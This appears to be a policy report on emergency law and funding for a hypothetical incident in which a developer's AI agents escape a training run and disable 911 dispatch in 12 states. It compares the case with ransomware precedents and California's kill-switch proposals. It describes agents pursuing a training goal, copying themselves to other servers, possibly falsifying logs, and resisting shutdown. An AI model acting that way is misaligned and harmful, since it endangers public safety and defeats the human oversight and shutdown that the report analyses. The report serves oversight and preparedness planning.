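| Loss in the test case | $60 million | $6 million |
| Loss per resident | $1.52 | $9.33 |
| Result | $19.5 million short | More than four times the indicator |

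California would miss the threshold even if all its losses counted, while Vermont would meet it if only 22 percent of its losses counted. FEMA also requires at least $1 million in damage, but that makes no difference here because the minimum is lower than Vermont's figure.

Many of the losses would not count. The calculation includes emergency measures by state and local governments and certain non-profits, debris removal, and the uninsured cost of repairing public facilities. In the test case, it would cover dispatchers' overtime and temporary equipment, but not lost business, lost tax revenue, the ordinary wages of permanent staff, or anything a cyber insurance policy paid for. It is less clear whether rebuilding a corrupted dispatch system counts as repairing a damaged facility.

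An event must fit the definition of a major disaster even if it meets the indicator, which measures whether the state can cope. Vermont meets the indicator but not the definition, and California meets neither. Both states could still request an emergency declaration, because that request does not have to meet the indicator.

Even for a storm, comparing a state's costs with its indicator is only a guide. *Disaster Assistance*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the same process for aid to individuals, in which FEMA weighs set factors and the president approves or denies the request. In 2012 the GAO found that 99 percent of the declarations it studied had exceeded the state indicator, but Stienstra and colleagues found that since January 2025 states with costs above the indicator have not consistently received aid.

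A major disaster declaration can also take months. Delaware's governor asked for help in March 2026 after a severe winter storm in February, and President Trump declared a major disaster on 29 May. The state's eligible costs came to $4.08 per resident, more than twice the indicator. Two of the three counties in the request received Public Assistance, and the third, where costs were 50 cents per resident, did not.

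The state normally pays up to a quarter of eligible costs. FEMA recommends raising the federal share from 75 percent to as much as 90 percent only for very large disasters. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets the 2026 threshold at $189 per resident, or about $122 million for Vermont and $7.5 billion for California, far above anything in the test case.

Individuals would probably receive little aid. When deciding whether to help with housing and other personal needs, FEMA mainly compares uninsured damage to homes with the state's ability to raise revenue, and a software outage damages no homes. FEMA also considers casualties, so the death on day 20 would slightly strengthen a request. An emergency declaration could allow a grant for the victim's funeral, but only if it authorised aid to individuals.

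At a governor's request, the Small Business Administration can declare a disaster and offer businesses loans without any decision by the president. The law behind those loans defines a disaster as a sudden event that causes severe damage, with an open-ended list of examples. A private ambulance company that lost nine days of income might therefore get a loan more easily than its county could get a grant, though the company would have to repay the money.

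### Precedents from water, disease and software

The contamination of the water supply in Flint, Michigan, is the clearest precedent for a harmful event that fell outside the definition of a major disaster. Governor Rick Snyder asked for a major disaster declaration in January 2016. President Obama declared an emergency instead, and FEMA explained that the contamination had not resulted from a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion. The expensive damage to the city's pipes did not change the legal category. Flint received bottled water and filters under the emergency declaration.

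The COVID-19 pandemic shows how broadly the categories can be applied. On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency without waiting for governors to ask. He then issued the first major disaster declarations for an infectious disease, and all 50 states eventually received one. Earlier outbreaks had received only emergency declarations under the Stafford Act, such as those that helped New York and New Jersey fight mosquitoes carrying West Nile virus in 2000.

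The lack of a single location for the harm need not prevent a disaster declaration for an AI incident. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA paid for vaccination, medical care and the use of the National Guard, although the virus had spread across every state. The harm's cause could still be an obstacle. The statute gives only examples of natural catastrophes, so the term could include a virus, which is at least natural. A president who called harmful software a major disaster would be going further than the COVID-19 declarations did, because software is not natural.

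No recent large cyber incident led to a Stafford Act declaration. When criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut in May 2021, the Department of Transportation relaxed limits on truck drivers' hours so more fuel could move by road. After the 2024 attack on the payments company Change Healthcare, Medicare advanced money to hospitals and doctors. The closest parallel to the test case came that July, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and disrupted 911 services in several states. Most of those services recovered within hours.

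These events do not rule out a cyber emergency declaration. In the first two, agencies had other powers or money, and in the third the worst disruption was brief. None of them disabled public dispatch systems in a dozen states for nine days. State officials should still expect a first request to take time, because FEMA would have no precedent to follow.

### The federal cyber response fund

Congress created a separate mechanism for cyber incidents in the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, part of the infrastructure law of November 2021. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director, may declare a "significant incident" if the Secretary finds that one has happened or is about to happen, and that existing resources are probably insufficient.

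The definition closely follows the one in the 2016 cyber directive and suits the test case much better than the Stafford Act's. It requires no physical damage and no request from a governor. After a declaration, CISA coordinates federal work on the affected systems. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

A declaration also makes the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund available. Congress provided $100 million for the fund, in yearly instalments of $20 million from 2022 to 2026. CISA can spend the money on finding intruders, analysing malicious code and restoring networks, or grant it to state and local governments, for instance to replace hardware and software. A Stafford Act emergency declaration would not fund that kind of permanent repair.

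No Secretary appears to have used the power, so nobody knows how quickly the money would arrive or how CISA would divide it among states. Even the full $100 million would cover only a third of the losses in the test case, and the fund is not meant for extra ambulance crews. A governor would do best to request both declarations, one for the people without ambulances and the other for the computers. The Secretary's power expires in November 2028 unless Congress extends it.

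### The shift to the states since 2025

On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order declaring that states, local governments and even individuals should be responsible for preparedness, with federal support. The order listed cyber attacks as a risk, alongside wildfires, hurricanes and space weather. It required federal officials to write a national resilience strategy and revise several preparedness policies, but provided no new money for states.

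The FEMA Review Council approved its final report in May 2026. The report does not recommend abolishing the agency, but its proposals could reduce the number of disasters that receive federal support, according to PBS's *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, the main proposals for states are to raise the damage indicator to account for past inflation, vary the share of costs each state pays to reward preparation, and turn Public Assistance into an up-front lump sum that states manage themselves.

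A higher indicator would make little difference to the test case. Even if the indicator were four times its present level, Vermont would need only $5.2 million in eligible costs to meet it. A higher indicator also would not change the definition of a major disaster.

The proposed RAPID programme would send a lump sum to state treasuries within 30 days of a declaration, according to Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum*. FEMA would calculate the sum from the characteristics of the hazard and the population affected, rather than counting damage site by site. This is harder to do for an AI incident. Engineers can measure wind speed or flood height, but there is no agreed equivalent for an AI failure. Hours of lost dispatch service per resident would be a reasonable place to start.

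Little of this is law. FEMA's criteria for recommending declarations can change by executive action, but at least half of the Council's recommendations require action by Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026). The Council wanted to phase in the recommendations over two to three years.

The main bill is H.R. 4669, the bipartisan Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act. A House committee approved it in September 2025. No senator had introduced a matching bill by May 2026, and Congress was still considering H.R. 4669 in September 2026. For small disasters, it would let governors choose a block grant worth 80 percent of the estimated federal share. At the usual federal share of 75 percent, a state with $2 million in eligible costs would get $1.2 million quickly instead of $1.5 million later.

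**Preparedness grants** help states hire staff, buy equipment and run exercises. The Department of Homeland Security had about $2 billion for them in fiscal year 2026, according to Stienstra and colleagues. These grants could pay for a joint exercise with an AI developer. States have sued over the terms, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department could not make such grants depend on a state's help with immigration enforcement.

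**Mitigation grants** pay for work that reduces future damage. In April 2025 FEMA cancelled Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, its main competitive grant programme for pre-disaster mitigation. Twenty states sued, and in December a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled the cancellation unlawful. The Congressional Research Service again listed the programme among mitigation grants in September 2026. FEMA also announced $1.1 billion for flood projects in April 2026 (FEMA, 2026). This money is for physical hazards and would do almost nothing to protect a dispatch system from AI agents.

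**Cyber grants** are more relevant. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program received $1 billion over four years from 2022, but the last instalment, for 2025, was only $100 million. The GAO reported in April 2025 that the programme had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects by August 2024. Its authority lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it through temporary spending laws. The House passed a longer renewal in November 2025. States cannot plan multi-year upgrades to 911 security when the programme is extended only a few months at a time.

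FEMA also has fewer people to send. In 2023, the GAO reported that the agency was already about 35 percent short of its staffing goal for disaster work. In September 2025, it reported that FEMA's total workforce had fallen from about 25,800 to 23,350 in the first five months of that year. The Council wants further reductions after a review. *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Council's call for a "lean FEMA workforce" as perhaps its most worrying recommendation.

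### Whether states should pay for more

Supporters of the shift start from how much states already do. State and local authorities managed 28,469 incidents in fiscal year 2025, and governors declared 439 emergencies or disasters, according to Stienstra and colleagues. The president declared 61 major disasters. Supporters argue that states should also take on the smaller of those disasters, and that easy access to federal money weakens the incentive to save and prepare. Kevin Guthrie, Florida's emergency management director, wants the federal government in "a supporting role, not a supplanting role", News From The States reported.

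The damage indicator gives this view some support. FEMA and the GAO have both concluded that it is too low. It was $1.11 per resident in 2004 and $1.89 in 2025, according to FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds*, and for years before 2004 FEMA did not adjust it for inflation. A state of Vermont's size can reach the threshold with about $1.3 million in damage, a small bill for most state governments, though a large one for a town.

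Critics reply that some states have much less capacity than others. The average state has 168 full-time emergency management staff, but Wyoming has 22 and California 1,878. In fiscal year 2025, sixteen states reported layoffs or hiring freezes, and nearly 14 percent of full-time posts across the states were vacant. Only 28 states run their own version of Public Assistance, and 15 have a programme for individuals. Capacity varies even more among local governments. Rural counties made up almost two-thirds of the counties in major disaster declarations from 2016 to 2025, according to Brookings' *How do rural communities fit into FEMA’s disaster response and recovery?* (2026), and they more often lack the staff to manage the aid.

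Critics also argue that states would struggle to pay for very large shocks, because they generally have to balance their budgets and cannot borrow through a crisis as the federal government can. Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) compared each state's reserves with its highest year of federal disaster aid and concluded that the costliest disasters could use up those reserves. Mutual aid helps when some states escape the damage. Between January 2024 and May 2025, members of the interstate compact sent 15,146 people to 24 states.

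Several premises behind the shift do not hold for AI incidents. A state can estimate how often its rivers flood and save accordingly, but it has no record from which to estimate how often AI agents will disable its dispatch systems. A state can also reduce flood damage by changing its building rules, but Vermont has no comparable control over a training run in Texas. And a software failure that hits a dozen states at once is the kind of shock where federal borrowing and staff help most.

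The argument for local preparation is stronger. A county can keep paper maps, spare radios and a rehearsed manual dispatch procedure at modest cost, and these would help whether an AI agent, a criminal or a storm caused the failure. States could reasonably pay for them while the federal government remained responsible for failures that affect many states at once.

An AI incident, unlike most hurricanes, may also involve a company that might have to pay. The Stafford Act lets the federal government recover its costs from anyone who intentionally causes the condition that made aid necessary. That rule probably wouldn't cover a developer whose agents escaped by accident. States and counties could sue under other laws, but they would have to pay their dispatchers and ambulance crews long before any judgment.

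## What states did when ransomware struck

No recent large cyber incident has led to a Stafford Act declaration, but several governors have declared state emergencies over ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand payment to unlock them. An attack is a useful precedent for the test case if it had a digital cause, hit many public bodies at once, and led to a state-run response with federal support. The August 2019 attack on Texas local governments fits best. The 2018 attack in Colorado hit only one department, but it was the first that a state handled as a disaster.

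None of the attacks described below is known to have involved AI agents, and no state appears to have published an account of an attack that did. The 2025 attack on Nevada's state government seems to be better documented than any larger attack on a state government in 2026.

### Colorado, 2018

In February 2018 a state employee set up a temporary test server for Colorado's transport department without the usual security controls. Attackers found it almost immediately and guessed the password after about 40,000 attempts, The Colorado Sun reported. On 21 February, ransomware called SamSam began encrypting the department's computers. The governor's technology office had the systems running again within a week, and its staff went home on 28 February thinking the attack was over. But they had searched only for SamSam and missed other tools the attackers had left behind, and the ransomware was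 spreading again by the next morning.

Debbi Blyth, the state's chief information security officer, then called the emergency management office, and Governor John Hickenlooper declared an emergency the same day, 1 March. About six cyber specialists from the National Guard arrived on 2 March and stayed for a week. On 3 March, the transport department, the technology office and the emergency managers formed a unified command. According to StateScoop's *What Colorado learned from treating a cyberattack like a disaster*, the declaration let Colorado borrow workers from other states, who helped reinstall software on the infected machines. The FBI was on site "the entire time" gathering evidence, Blyth says in SearchSecurity's *Colorado CISO details SamSam ransomware attack, recovery*. A federal grand jury indicted two Iranian men that November.

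Much of the emergency managers' help was logistical. Technicians had been working shifts of 18 hours or more and living on junk food, so the emergency managers organised shifts, meals and drinking water. The Guard introduced twice-daily meetings at which everyone reported any new infection. Cyberkraft's *Colorado DOT Lessons Learned from 2018 Ransomware Attacks* (2022), which reproduces the state's own summary, dates the end of containment to 8 March, a week after the declaration. Blyth later said she wished she had called for help a week sooner.

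### Louisiana, 2019

Louisiana Governor John Bel Edwards declared a statewide emergency on 24 July 2019, after malware hit the school systems of Sabine, Morehouse and Ouachita parishes. The state's homeland security and emergency preparedness office coordinated the response. According to the governor's office, this was the first use of a new cybersecurity section of the state's emergency plan. The National Guard, the State Police and the state technology office provided experts, and the state coordinated with the FBI.

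State and federal investigators were already working on the case before the declaration, but EdScoop reported that the declaration made more experts available and settled who would lead. When it was issued, officials had not publicly confirmed that the malware was ransomware. A governor could likewise act if dispatch systems failed without explanation, before anyone had identified AI agents as the cause.

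A second attack, in November, hit Louisiana's state agencies and closed motor vehicle offices for days. Edwards said the state had not paid a ransom. Both attacks led to statewide emergency declarations, according to CyberScoop's *DHS official briefs senators on state ransomware threats in classified meeting*.

### Texas, 2019

The Texas response moved much faster than Colorado's. Amanda Crawford, who ran the state's technology department, gave the Senate a detailed timeline. Crawford (2020), in *Statement Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security*, describes the first day, Friday 16 August:

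| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:36 am | The department learns that ransomware has hit eight local governments |
| About 10:30 am | Eleven more have reported attacks, and one town's water control system has stopped working |
| Shortly after 11 am | Governor Greg Abbott declares a statewide disaster |
| Noon | State and federal responders are at work in the state's emergency operations centre |
| 2:30 pm | Officials hold a conference call with every body that might be affected |

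By noon on Saturday, responders had identified all 23 victims and decided which needed help first. The technology department led the response under a plan the legislature had required in 2017, while the emergency management division ran the operations centre. The Texas Military Department, which includes the state's National Guard, sent teams into the field. The FBI investigated the crime, CISA analysed the malware, and FEMA observed.

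CISA's involvement started badly because state officials did not understand its role or what help it could provide. Crawford asked for a single federal contact who could bring in other agencies. That request supports the case for making CISA the contact in an AI incident.

The victims also shared a supplier, as in the test case. *Cyber Response State Authorities* (2019) describes the event as an attack on TSM Consulting Services, a private company that managed computers for local governments.

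Crawford told senators that teams had visited every site by the end of 18 August. *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (2020), an award application from her department, the Texas Department of Information Resources, puts this two days later. Both accounts give 23 August as the day when all the victims could manage without state help, although they still had rebuilding to do. *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack*, an Associated Press report in the Christian Science Monitor based on thousands of pages of documents, describes a less orderly response than the official accounts do, with days of disruption and frustration in small towns.

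### Nevada and Saint Paul, 2025

Attackers were inside Nevada's state network for more than three months before anyone noticed. On 14 May 2025, an employee downloaded a fake version of a common administration tool, which installed a backdoor, according to NDTV's *Cyberattack in Nevada Started in May but Only Discovered in August*. The attack disrupted more than 60 state agencies in late August. State offices paused in-person services on 25 August, but 911 call-taking continued (Nevada Governor's Office, *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues*, 2025).

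Nevada's Governor's Technology Office led the response. Within hours it had brought in specialists from Mandiant, Microsoft and other companies under its cyber insurance and existing state contracts, according to the office's *Nevada Completes 28-Day Recovery from Statewide Cyber Incident*. CISA also helped. There is no clear public record that Governor Joe Lombardo formally declared an emergency.

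A month earlier, attackers had struck Saint Paul, the capital of Minnesota. Governor Tim Walz sent the Guard's cyber specialists because the attack was more than the city and its contractors could handle. The city refused to pay a ransom. The case shows that a governor may send the Guard to help with a purely local cyber emergency, but an attack on a single city is a weak precedent for a failure in 12 states.

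| | Colorado | Louisiana schools | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies hit | One department, about half of its computers | At least three school systems | 23 local governments | More than 60 state agencies |
| Declaration | Eight days after detection | Three days after the attack on Sabine Parish | Same morning | No clear record |
| Lead | Three agencies in a unified command | Emergency preparedness office | Technology department | Technology office |
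| Recovery | 80 percent of systems in a month | No clear figure | State help ended after a week | 28 days |
| Reported cost | $1.5 million to $1.7 million | No clear figure | About $250,000 | $1.3 million |
| Ransom paid | No | No clear record | No | No |

The states' cost figures are not comparable. Texas's covers only the state's response, not what the 23 local governments spent on rebuilding. Colorado's covers overtime, meals and equipment but leaves out the $11.9 million the legislature then added for security. Insurance paid Nevada's $1.3 million, and a cybersecurity executive quoted by NDTV doubted that it included the economic cost of the shutdown.

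### The National Guard's legal status

Guard members are mostly part-time soldiers and airmen who can serve either their state or the federal government. Their legal status on a given day determines who commands them and who pays.

| Status | Commander | Who pays | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | Governor |
| Title 32 duty | Governor | Federal government | Governor, with federal approval |
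| Federal service (Title 10) | President | Federal government | President |

The deployments in Colorado, Texas and Saint Paul all followed a governor's decision, so the Guard members were probably on state active duty, which is the quickest option because the governor does not need federal approval. If the president later declared a Stafford Act emergency, the state could ask FEMA to reimburse most of the eligible cost.

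Duty under Title 32 of the U.S. Code is better for a state's budget because the federal government pays for it, and the governor still keeps command. Federal officials used it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. But their approval can take time, so a governor facing a dispatch failure would do best to start with state active duty and ask to convert it to Title 32 duty.

In federal service, Guard members answer to the president, and federal law generally bars them from enforcing civilian law. A single national commander could move specialists among the 12 states in the test case, but a governor could lose the state's own specialists while its 911 centres were still down. No duty status gives a Guard team an automatic right to access a developer's servers.

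### What worked

A standing plan saved Texas hours. StateTech (2019) reports that the technology department had spent two years settling agreements with the Texas Military Department. In 2019 the legislature also added cyber events to the state's definition of a disaster, removing doubt about whether they qualify, which remains under the Stafford Act. Colorado had a plan too, but staff had not practised it enough to use it confidently, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups, and coordination* (2019). The plan did not specify what should trigger a call for more help, which may explain the lost week. States have to do this planning largely on their own initiative. The National Governors Association's *State Cyber Disruption Response Plans* (2019) notes that the national cyber response plan neither requires states to follow it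 nor pays them to.

Plans for physical disasters can make a cyber incident worse. Colorado's transport department had instructed staff to move with their laptops to the public health department's headquarters, which could have spread the ransomware to a second agency. Two employees set off before officials stopped them.

Having a single agency coordinate the response helped in every case, but the evidence does not show that any one type of agency is better suited to the role. The technology department led in Texas and the emergency office led in Louisiana. Texas probably had the best arrangement, because the people who understood the malware made the technical decisions while emergency managers handled transport, communications and contact with local officials.

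Contracts signed in advance let Nevada and Texas bring in specialists without a procurement process. The Texas contract, which local governments could also use, had no retainer fee, fixed the prices and response times, and required background checks beforehand.

**Offline backups** made it much easier to refuse a ransom. Colorado had finished a new backup system the year before and kept it separate from the network, so the attackers could not reach it. In PBS's *House Oversight hearing on defending the U.S. electric grid against cyber threats*, Crawford said Texas bodies with backups were also in a better position than those without. Colorado had not protected its network diagrams as carefully, and technicians had to redraw them from memory after the ransomware encrypted them.

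These lessons come from a handful of cases, and the officials in charge wrote or supplied most of the accounts. Texas may have recovered faster than Colorado partly because its victims were mostly small. But states that organised their responses quite differently used the same practices, and it is easy to see how each practice would save time.

### Testing the analogy

States don't expect ransomware gangs to help repair the damage, but the developer in the test case probably wants the attack to stop. From day 2, it could explain how its agents got into the supplier's systems and what they changed there. Colorado learned these details about its own attack only later, from forensic experts. Existing ransomware plans probably don't cover who should deal with a cooperative developer or how to check the information it provides.

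Victims of ransomware can protect themselves by isolating their own systems. Colorado kept SamSam out of other agencies by cutting off the transport department's network. A dispatch centre should likewise disconnect from the software supplier on day 1. This might stop further damage, but it would not restore dispatch, which depends on the supplier's software. It also would not stop the agents from attacking the supplier's other customers, and only the developer can halt the training run.

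Even that may not be enough if the agents have started copies of themselves on other computers. In Colorado's false recovery, technicians removed the ransomware they knew about and switched the systems back on while the attackers still had a way in. The equivalent mistake in the test case would be to reconnect as soon as the developer announced it had stopped the run. Before reconnecting, the supplier should change its passwords and rebuild from clean backups, and the developer should account for every copy it can trace.

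Ransomware responders also benefit when every victim has the same malware. In Texas, specialists at Texas A&M University and CISA could analyse that malware for all 23 local governments. If AI agents varied their methods, all 12 states could use the developer's logs as common evidence, though somebody would have to check the logs for the kind of falsification seen in the Hugging Face breach.

A ransom demand shows that a failure is an attack. Agents that didn't want money would have no reason to leave one. Victims also couldn't buy a decryption key from them, so offline backups would matter even more than they do against ransomware.

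Each of these emergencies also took place within one state, so Colorado could call on other states whose computers were working. In the test case, many of the 12 states may have contracts with the same few companies. A contract that guarantees a response within hours is less useful if the contractor has promised the same staff to its other clients. States could reduce this risk by asking contractors how many clients they can serve at once.

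The consequences for public safety would also be worse. Colorado's traffic systems and Nevada's 911 call-taking kept working, and the water control system in Texas was the most dangerous failure in the four states. A transport department can get through a month of partial recovery if it finds a way to pay its staff, but a county cannot wait even a day to send ambulances. Manual dispatch should therefore come before computer repairs.

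States could apply these lessons by adding to their ransomware plans, without writing a separate AI plan. The additions could include an officer responsible for contacting the developer, a place for its engineers on the daily coordination calls, and a rule on when local offices may reconnect. These measures assume that the developer cooperates. If it refused to stop the training run, the ransomware cases would offer little guidance, because none of the governors in those cases could reach the attacker with a legal order.

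## Whether a governor can order an AI developer to stop

California has no law written for shutting down a dangerous AI system. In the test case, its governor would have to use general emergency powers, which would probably support an order telling the developer to stop its agents. The governor used the same powers in March 2020 to close much of the state's economy. But no governor is known to have used them against an AI developer, and the penalty for disobeying an order is small. A state report of November 2026 proposes a dedicated shutdown power, which only the Legislature can create.

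### What the Emergency Services Act allows

A governor facing the test case might take four kinds of action. California's Emergency Services Act, part of the Government Code, has separate rules for each.

| Action | Sections | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring an emergency | 8558 | None until the governor uses the powers it unlocks |
| Directing state agencies | 8627, 8571 | Indirect, for instance through state contracts |
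| Commandeering private property | 8572 | The state may take or use what it needs, and must pay |
| Ordering a company to cease an activity | 8567, 8627 | A duty to obey, if the courts uphold the order |

Section 8558 defines a state of emergency as conditions of disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property within the state". Its examples include fire, flood, epidemic and "cyberterrorism". AI agents pursuing a training goal are not terrorists in the usual sense, but the list also includes "other conditions". The event must also be likely to overwhelm any single county or city, and a failure of 911 dispatch in several counties would meet that test.

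The words "within the state" could be a bigger obstacle. If the agents had disabled dispatch in Vermont but not in California, Vermont's governor would have little authority over the developer, and California's governor, who would have that authority, would have no emergency on which to base an order. The test case avoids this problem because California has losses of its own.

An emergency declaration does not by itself require the developer to do anything. It gives the governor "complete authority over all agencies of the state government", but governors also direct agencies without one. In a March 2026 order on procurement, for example, the Governor of California (2026) told the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions that label companies supply chain risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the order imposed no immediate new requirements on private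 companies, although it could lead to new terms in state contracts.

During an emergency, section 8571 also lets the governor "suspend any regulatory statute" that would hinder the response. The governor could arguably use this power to suspend the clause in AB 979 that keeps shared threat data from counties, but suspending a statute cannot require a developer to stop.

Section 8572 allows the governor to "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel", and the state must pay "the reasonable value". In 2020 Governor Newsom told agencies to prepare to commandeer hotels and medical facilities. Commandeering is a poor way to stop an AI system, because officials who took over a company's computers would still need its engineers to tell them what to switch off. The power could help the state obtain spare equipment, or pay engineers willing to help a county. Forcing engineers to work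 would invite a constitutional challenge.

Ordering a company to stop an activity is different because the company keeps its property and carries out the order itself. Section 8567 gives the governor's emergency orders "the force and effect of law". Section 8627 also gives the governor the state's police power, its general authority to protect health and safety, within the area the governor designates. Newsom relied on these provisions for his March 2020 stay-at-home order. In 2021, in *Newsom v. Superior Court*, a case about election procedures, a state appeals court held that the Act lets a governor make rules that would normally need a statute. The court found this constitutional partly because the governor must end an emergency as soon as possible and the Legislature can end it at any time.

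A developer could argue that the Legislature already addressed frontier AI in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure without creating any power to stop a model. That argument might succeed against a ban lasting months. It is weaker against a short order during a 911 failure, since the Emergency Services Act covers dangers of every kind. UA.News correctly reports that California lacks the authority to shut models down immediately under the framework proposed in the November report, but this does not rule out an order under the Emergency Services Act.

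Enforcement is the Act's main weakness. Wilfully disobeying a lawful order is a misdemeanour, with a maximum fine of $1,000 and a maximum jail term of six months. The fine is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, though its executives might take jail more seriously. If the developer refused to comply, the state would probably have to ask a court to enforce the order.

### Texas, and the limits that followed COVID-19

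The Texas Disaster Act grants similar powers and fits a software failure slightly better, because its definition of a disaster expressly includes a "cybersecurity event". The governor's orders have the force of law, and the governor may commandeer private property if the state compensates the owner. A declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it. The Act exists to protect people and communities in Texas, so if the outage had not reached the state, the governor would have to argue that servers in Texas running an attack were an imminent threat to Texans too.

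Several states restricted their governors' emergency powers after COVID-19. In 2021 Kentucky's legislature set a 30-day limit on many emergency orders, including those that restrict businesses, unless lawmakers agree to extend them. Pennsylvania's voters approved a 21-day limit on disaster declarations, and New York's legislature withdrew the extra powers it had given Governor Andrew Cuomo. The time limits would not prevent an order during a nine-day outage, but they would matter if a governor wanted to keep a developer from resuming training for several months while investigators worked.

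### From SB 1047 to the proposals of November 2026

"Kill switch" can mean a company's technical ability to stop its own model, or a government's legal power to make the company do so. Newsom said the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" when he signed an executive order on the subject in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

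SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required some AI developers to be able to shut down their models, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly. The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy or derivative that the developer controlled. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to shut down promptly and describe in detail when it would do so. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules.

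TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". In his veto message, he also warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", according to CalMatters. SB 53 followed in 2025 as a compromise that did not include a shutdown duty.

The breaches of 2026 revived the idea. Besides wider incident reporting, Newsom's order of 18 September asked for recommendations on a shutdown mechanism that an independent organisation would continually check for effectiveness, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not itself require companies to install one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains, although the headline of NDTV Profit's *Reining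 In Silicon Valley?* (2026) said that California had mandated a kill switch for all new models.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November, and Newsom promoted it two days later. It first proposes that each developer write a plan for containing a dangerous model, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account, adds that developers would prepare these plans with their cloud providers. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

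The state would intervene only if that failed. According to UA.News, officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and withdraw the order once it had passed. Cal OES would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a remedy for companies that refuse to act, while Al Bayan also includes companies that are unable to. The broader version is better, since a developer that has lost control of its agents may be willing to stop them but not know how.

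A separate proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California wants the state to have the power to cap the development and use of such systems. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, CalMatters reports. Unlike a shutdown order, a cap would apply before anything had gone wrong and might last for years. The Emergency Services Act offers little support for a cap, since emergency orders lapse when the emergency ends. Legislators would also have to define how much help from AI turns ordinary engineering into self-improvement, and the published accounts of the report include no such threshold.

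### What needs legislation

Under existing law, the governor can declare an emergency, draft a shutdown order in advance and direct Cal OES to rehearse it. Only the Legislature can require developers to maintain and test a shutdown plan, set large penalties for disobeying an order, or create a lasting cap on self-improvement. The state would also need legislation to order a shutdown without first declaring an emergency.

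Any such law will almost certainly depend on Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January 2027. Legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December, which leaves Newsom less than a month to sign one. Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. The change of governor therefore poses little immediate threat to the proposal, although Becerra may want different terms. He will inherit the existing emergency powers on his first day.

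Timing may be a bigger problem. An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Someone else will also have to champion the proposal, because Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, is leaving for Congress.

### Is the developer within the state's reach?

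The case for a state shutdown power rests on three premises: the developer is within the state's reach, delay is harmful, and no federal body can order a shutdown. The first premise is strong in California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters. The governor can serve an order on a company's executives in San Francisco even if its servers are elsewhere.

Opponents would object that the order controls business in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere with it too much. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farmers were in other states. The producers argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.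 The Court rejected that as a general rule and treated discrimination against out-of-state businesses as the main concern.

The decision helps California, but it concerned sales within the state, whereas a shutdown order would stop computers in Texas. The Court also distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Most justices would still let courts strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. An order to a San Francisco company whose AI agents are disabling Californian dispatch centres should survive. A cap on self-improvement would be harder to defend, because it could burden commerce nationwide, while California's benefit would be a reduction in a risk that nobody can measure well.

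If a military office depended on a model, a state order to disable it could interfere with federal operations, which states may not directly control. Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the safety settings of models that the company supplied under contract. A state order could exempt copies that the federal government uses, but those copies might be just as dangerous as the others. Cal OES would at least need to know which federal agencies to call before it acted.

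### Is delay costly enough to justify acting first?

In the test case, losses average about $33 million a day. Some losses would continue after the agents were stopped, because the supplier would still have to rebuild its systems. But stopping the agents would prevent them from breaking in again during the repairs, and a governor could reasonably consider that worth an immediate order.

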